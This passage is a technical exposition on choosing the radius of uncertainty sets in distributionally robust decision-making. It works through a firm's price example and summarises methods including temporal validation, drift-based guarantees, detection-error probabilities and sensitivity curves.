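A firm with several years of data can measure how far its prices have moved from year to year. Suppose the mean price in six successive years was 1.00, 1.10, 0.95, 1.05, 0.85 and 1.00, and each year has enough prices to make sampling error negligible. Every price is either 0 or 2, so the distance between two years is the difference between their means. The distances between successive years are 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. The firm could use the largest, 0.20, as its radius.

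It could also validate on later periods, by computing an output from each year's prices and scoring it on the next year's. As when it held out one year at a time, the selected radius depends on how it combines the scores:

- Minimizing the average cost gives a radius of 0.
- Minimizing the highest cost in any year gives 0.20, because the fall from 1.05 to 0.85 determines the result.

The average cost is lowest when the radius equals the average yearly fall, or zero if prices rose on average. The average fall is the first year's mean minus the last year's, divided by the number of steps, so the years in between don't affect it. This form of validation can detect a steady decline in prices, but not swings up and down.

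Suppose the mean price falls to 0.60 in the seventh year. A radius of 0.20 gives an excess cost of 0.02, compared with 0.08 at a radius of zero and nothing at 0.40. With only the first four years of data, when the largest fall was 0.15, the firm would have been slightly worse off. Neither rule could have selected 0.40, because the largest fall in the record is 0.25, even between years that are not adjacent.

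If the yearly distances are exchangeable, the next one has at most a one-in-six chance of exceeding all five earlier ones. To reduce this to 5%, the firm needs 19 earlier shifts, the same number Guo needs for a conformal radius with 95% coverage. Collecting more prices per year does not help, because six years of data contain only five yearly changes. Successive years may not be exchangeable, and Guo does not claim that the conformal radii cover the source distribution in real data.

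Sampling error makes the measured distances too large. With 100 prices a year, two years with the same distribution would appear 0.11 apart on average. For the firm with ten goods and 1,000 price vectors a year, the average apparent distance would be at least 0.82 even without any shift. The firm can avoid most of this error by comparing only the mean prices, since its costs depend only on those means.

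Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, develop a guarantee for distributions that drift over time. They assume a limit on the distance between each past distribution and next period's, and this limit usually grows with the age of the data. The ball is centered on the past observations, with more weight on recent ones. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the radius must be at least

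weighted average of the drift limits + allowance for sampling error.

The allowance depends on the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Including older observations increases the effective sample size but also the average drift. For a given radius, weighting each observation in proportion to the radius minus its drift limit gives the strongest guarantee. An observation whose limit exceeds the radius gets no weight.

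Suppose the firm records one price a month, the distribution moves by at most 0.05 a month, and the radius is 0.3. The last five prices then get weights of 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%, and the firm ignores all older ones. The average drift is 0.12, which leaves 0.18 for sampling error, and the five prices are worth about four equally weighted ones. If the firm weighted the last 60 months equally, the effective sample size would be 60, but the average drift would be 1.5. So a longer history does not reduce the required radius to zero, whereas it would if the distribution never changed.

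Keehan and colleagues also consider drawing a separate ball around each observation and using only the distributions that lie in every ball. They reject this because a ball around a single observation does not shrink as data accumulate, even when there is no drift.

Keehan and colleagues' guarantee requires bounded, independent outcomes and a known limit on drift. If the mean follows a random walk, a fixed limit may hold only with high probability, so the guarantee does not apply directly. In applications, they suggest choosing the drift limit and the radius by how well the resulting decisions perform. If an analyst measures this performance on earlier periods, the choice again depends on the shifts those periods happen to contain.

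### Holding out whole environments

An analyst can measure shifts between places in the same way, by holding out a whole city, hospital or supplier. The held-out unit should match the expected change, so a firm can hold out cities if it is about to enter a new one, or years if it is staying where it is.

For example, suppose a firm sells in four cities with stable mean prices of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. If it holds out one city at a time and minimizes the highest held-out cost, it selects a radius of 0.27, the amount by which the other three cities' average exceeds the lowest price. If it holds out years instead, the radius is close to zero. The larger radius is sensible for a fifth city that may resemble the cheapest of the four, but it would be needlessly cautious for another year in the same cities, as long as prices stay stable.

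Each city is one observation of how cities differ, so four cities are a small sample, and the result depends heavily on the cheapest one. This may be one reason Zaveri's selection rule, which scored settings on withheld image domains, gave no clear gain over pooled validation.

### Facts about the target distribution

Sutter and colleagues use partial knowledge of the target distribution itself. One of their examples is a heart-disease model trained on a sample in which older men are overrepresented. The analyst has no sample from the general population but knows that its mean age is between 40 and 45. Their method has three steps:

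1. Write the known fact as limits on the expected value of one or more features, such as age.
2. Reweight the data to satisfy these limits while keeping the relative entropy from the original data as low as possible.
3. Minimize the worst expected cost over a relative-entropy ball around the reweighted data, using only distributions that also satisfy the limits.

Suppose the firm has observed the prices 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 and knows that a recession will lower the mean price by at least 10%. The second step lowers the mean from 1 to 0.9 by raising the weight of the lowest price from 20% to 31% and lowering the weight of the highest from 20% to 11%, with the other weights in between.

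Since the center of the ball accounts for the shift, the radius has to cover only sampling error. In large samples, the certificate fails with probability of roughly e^(−rN), so 95% reliability requires a radius of log(20)/N, or 0.03 with 100 observations. Sutter and colleagues also prove a bound for samples of any size when the outcome can take only K values. This bound multiplies e^(−rN) by (N + 1)^K, which raises the radius to 0.12 with two possible prices and 100 observations. The radius goes to zero as data accumulate, but the protection against the known shift remains.

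The guarantee applies to a single target, the distribution closest to the source that satisfies the stated limits. If the firm knows only that the mean will fall by at least 10%, the mean of this target is exactly 10% lower. With ample data the firm would make about 0.9 units, and if the mean actually fell by 40%, its excess cost would be 0.045. Like any reweighting, the method also cannot represent a mean below the lowest observed price.

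The method is strongest when the known facts determine the whole shift. For example, an operator may want to predict the long-run cost of a new policy from costs recorded under an old one. If the operator knows both policies and how the system responds to each action, they can calculate how often each combination of situation and action will occur under the new policy, so only the costs are uncertain. Sutter and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on this problem and on training classifiers from biased samples.

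### Alternatives that the data could not easily rule out

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent study decision-makers who suspect that their model of the economy is wrong. These decision-makers consider the worst case over models close to the original in relative entropy. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) recommend using detection-error probabilities to decide how much robustness is plausible. They allow alternatives that a statistician could not easily tell apart from the original model.

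QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on work by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, explains the calculation. Imagine a statistician who has T observations and decides, by comparing likelihoods, whether they came from the original model or the worst-case one. The detection-error probability p is the average of the error rates when each model is true. It is 0.5 for models that are impossible to tell apart. The decision-maker chooses a value such as 0.10 and enlarges the set until the worst-case model reaches it. If the shocks are normal and the worst-case model shifts their mean by w standard deviations, then

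p = Φ(−|w|√T / 2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At p = 0.10, the admitted shift is 2.56/√T standard deviations. With the 235 quarters of postwar US data in the lecture, this is 0.167.

The admitted shift is thus always 2.56 standard errors of the mean. For the firm whose prices are 0 or 2, with a standard deviation of 1, this shift is about 0.26 with 100 observations, 0.081 with 1,000 and 0.026 with 10,000. The coverage radii for the same sample sizes were 0.27, 0.086 and 0.027. Although the detection-error rule has a different motivation, it also protects only against shifts about as large as the sampling error.

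In *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*, Bonhomme and Weidner (2018) apply the same kind of calibration to economic estimates. They shrink the size of the neighborhood around the reference model in proportion to 1/N, where N is the sample size. They measure size by a squared distance or by twice the relative entropy, so the corresponding shift falls as 1/√N. They use this scaling because it makes the problem tractable and lets both the bias from a wrong model and the sampling variance affect the result.

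This shrinkage makes sense if the decision-maker fears that the model has been wrong all along. A constant error affects every past observation, so a longer record limits how large the error could plausibly be. But a longer record doesn't help with a change that begins after the last observation, because that change affects none of the data.

Even a small shift can matter if its effects accumulate. In one QuantEcon example, p is 0.03 and the worst-case model lowers consumption growth by about 0.12 percentage points a quarter. After 60 years, expected log consumption is 0.29 lower if shocks are permanent and 0.06 lower if they fade. The firm's output decision covers a single year, so a small shift in its mean price has only a small effect.

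*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) recounts Levin and Williams's 2003 argument that building the set around a single model may give "somewhat illusory" robustness, because policymakers face much more uncertainty than a neighborhood of one model contains. Onatski and Williams (2003) suggested that robust policy rules were aggressive because economists had put too much weight on slow-moving dynamics when specifying the uncertainty. Calibrating the size of the set does not correct a poor choice of its center or shape.

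The firm could adapt the rule to future shifts by imagining a test on future sales instead of past ones. Suppose it knows the source distribution well and will review its output after 25 sales. At p = 0.10, the rule then admits a shift of about 2.56/√25 = 0.51, however many past prices the firm has. This radius depends on how soon the firm would notice a change, but it doesn't estimate how large the change will be. A firm that waited for more sales before reviewing its output would get a smaller radius, even though it would be exposed to an unnoticed shift for longer.

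### Choosing from a sensitivity curve

A decision-maker who has none of this information can compute decisions at a range of radii, plot their source cost and worst-case cost, and choose by judgment. It also helps to report the largest shift for which each decision's cost stays within an acceptable limit. The table shows these quantities for the single-good firm, with costs restated as profits, ample data, and a mean price of 1. The last two columns give the largest fall in the mean price at which expected profit stays at or above the limit.

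| Radius | Expected profit, no shift | Worst expected profit in the ball | Fall tolerated, limit 0.2 | Fall tolerated, limit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.480 | 0.320 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.455 | 0.245 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.420 | 0.180 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

If the firm needs a profit of at least 0.2, a radius of 0.2 raises the tolerated fall from 0.30 to 0.35 and costs 4% of its profit without a shift. Increasing the radius from 0.2 to 0.4 costs three times as much again and adds less than 0.02 to the tolerated fall, so a radius of around 0.2 looks reasonable. If the firm only has to avoid a loss, each further 0.1 of radius adds 0.05 to the tolerated fall, so it has more reason to choose a large radius. Gotoh and colleagues make a similar judgment when they choose a point on their mean-variance frontier.

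The worst expected profit in the ball is less useful on its own for choosing the radius. It falls as the radius grows, partly because a larger ball contains worse distributions, so the column compares different decisions under different shifts. The tolerated fall applies the same profit limit to every decision.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as the smallest change in its environment that makes its performance unacceptable. They develop an estimator for it and show that stability is harder to estimate when the acceptable deterioration is large. An estimate of stability therefore needs a margin for sampling error, especially when the estimate is high.

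In *The s-value* (2021), Gupta and Rothenhäusler use a similar measure for statistical findings. They find the smallest relative entropy needed to bring an estimated parameter to zero and convert it to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change is needed. For the firm, the parameter could be expected profit minus 0.2. If the firm makes one unit, the parameter reaches zero when the probability of the high price falls from 50% to 35%. The relative entropy of that change is 0.046, so the s-value is e^(−0.046), or 0.96.

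The analyst can also let only some variables shift and hold the conditional distribution of the others fixed. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest doing this to find possible sources of instability. When a decision depends on several uncertain quantities, the firm can use this search to identify which changes to investigate before it enlarges a ball that treats them all alike.

Choosing from a curve is subjective, but the other rules also depend on judgment. With a curve, two analysts with the same data can choose different radii, and an analyst who already favors a decision can pick the limit that justifies it. With the other rules, an analyst has to assume a drift limit, decide which past years are relevant or choose a detection-error probability of 0.10. An analyst who relies on source validation implicitly assumes there will be no shift.

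*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) adds that engineers find it easier to judge a tolerable error from knowledge of their field than to specify the size of an uncertainty set. Similarly, a firm may know that it needs a profit of 0.2 to pay its rent without knowing what Wasserstein radius to use. If the firm publishes the whole curve, readers who disagree with its limit can apply their own.

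This reply addresses the complaint about subjectivity better than the question of how much protection is enough. A tolerance of 0.35 means that the firm can survive a fall of about a third in the mean price, but it does not measure how likely a larger fall is. To judge that, the firm would have to look at earlier recessions, its customers' plans or the prices in its existing contracts.
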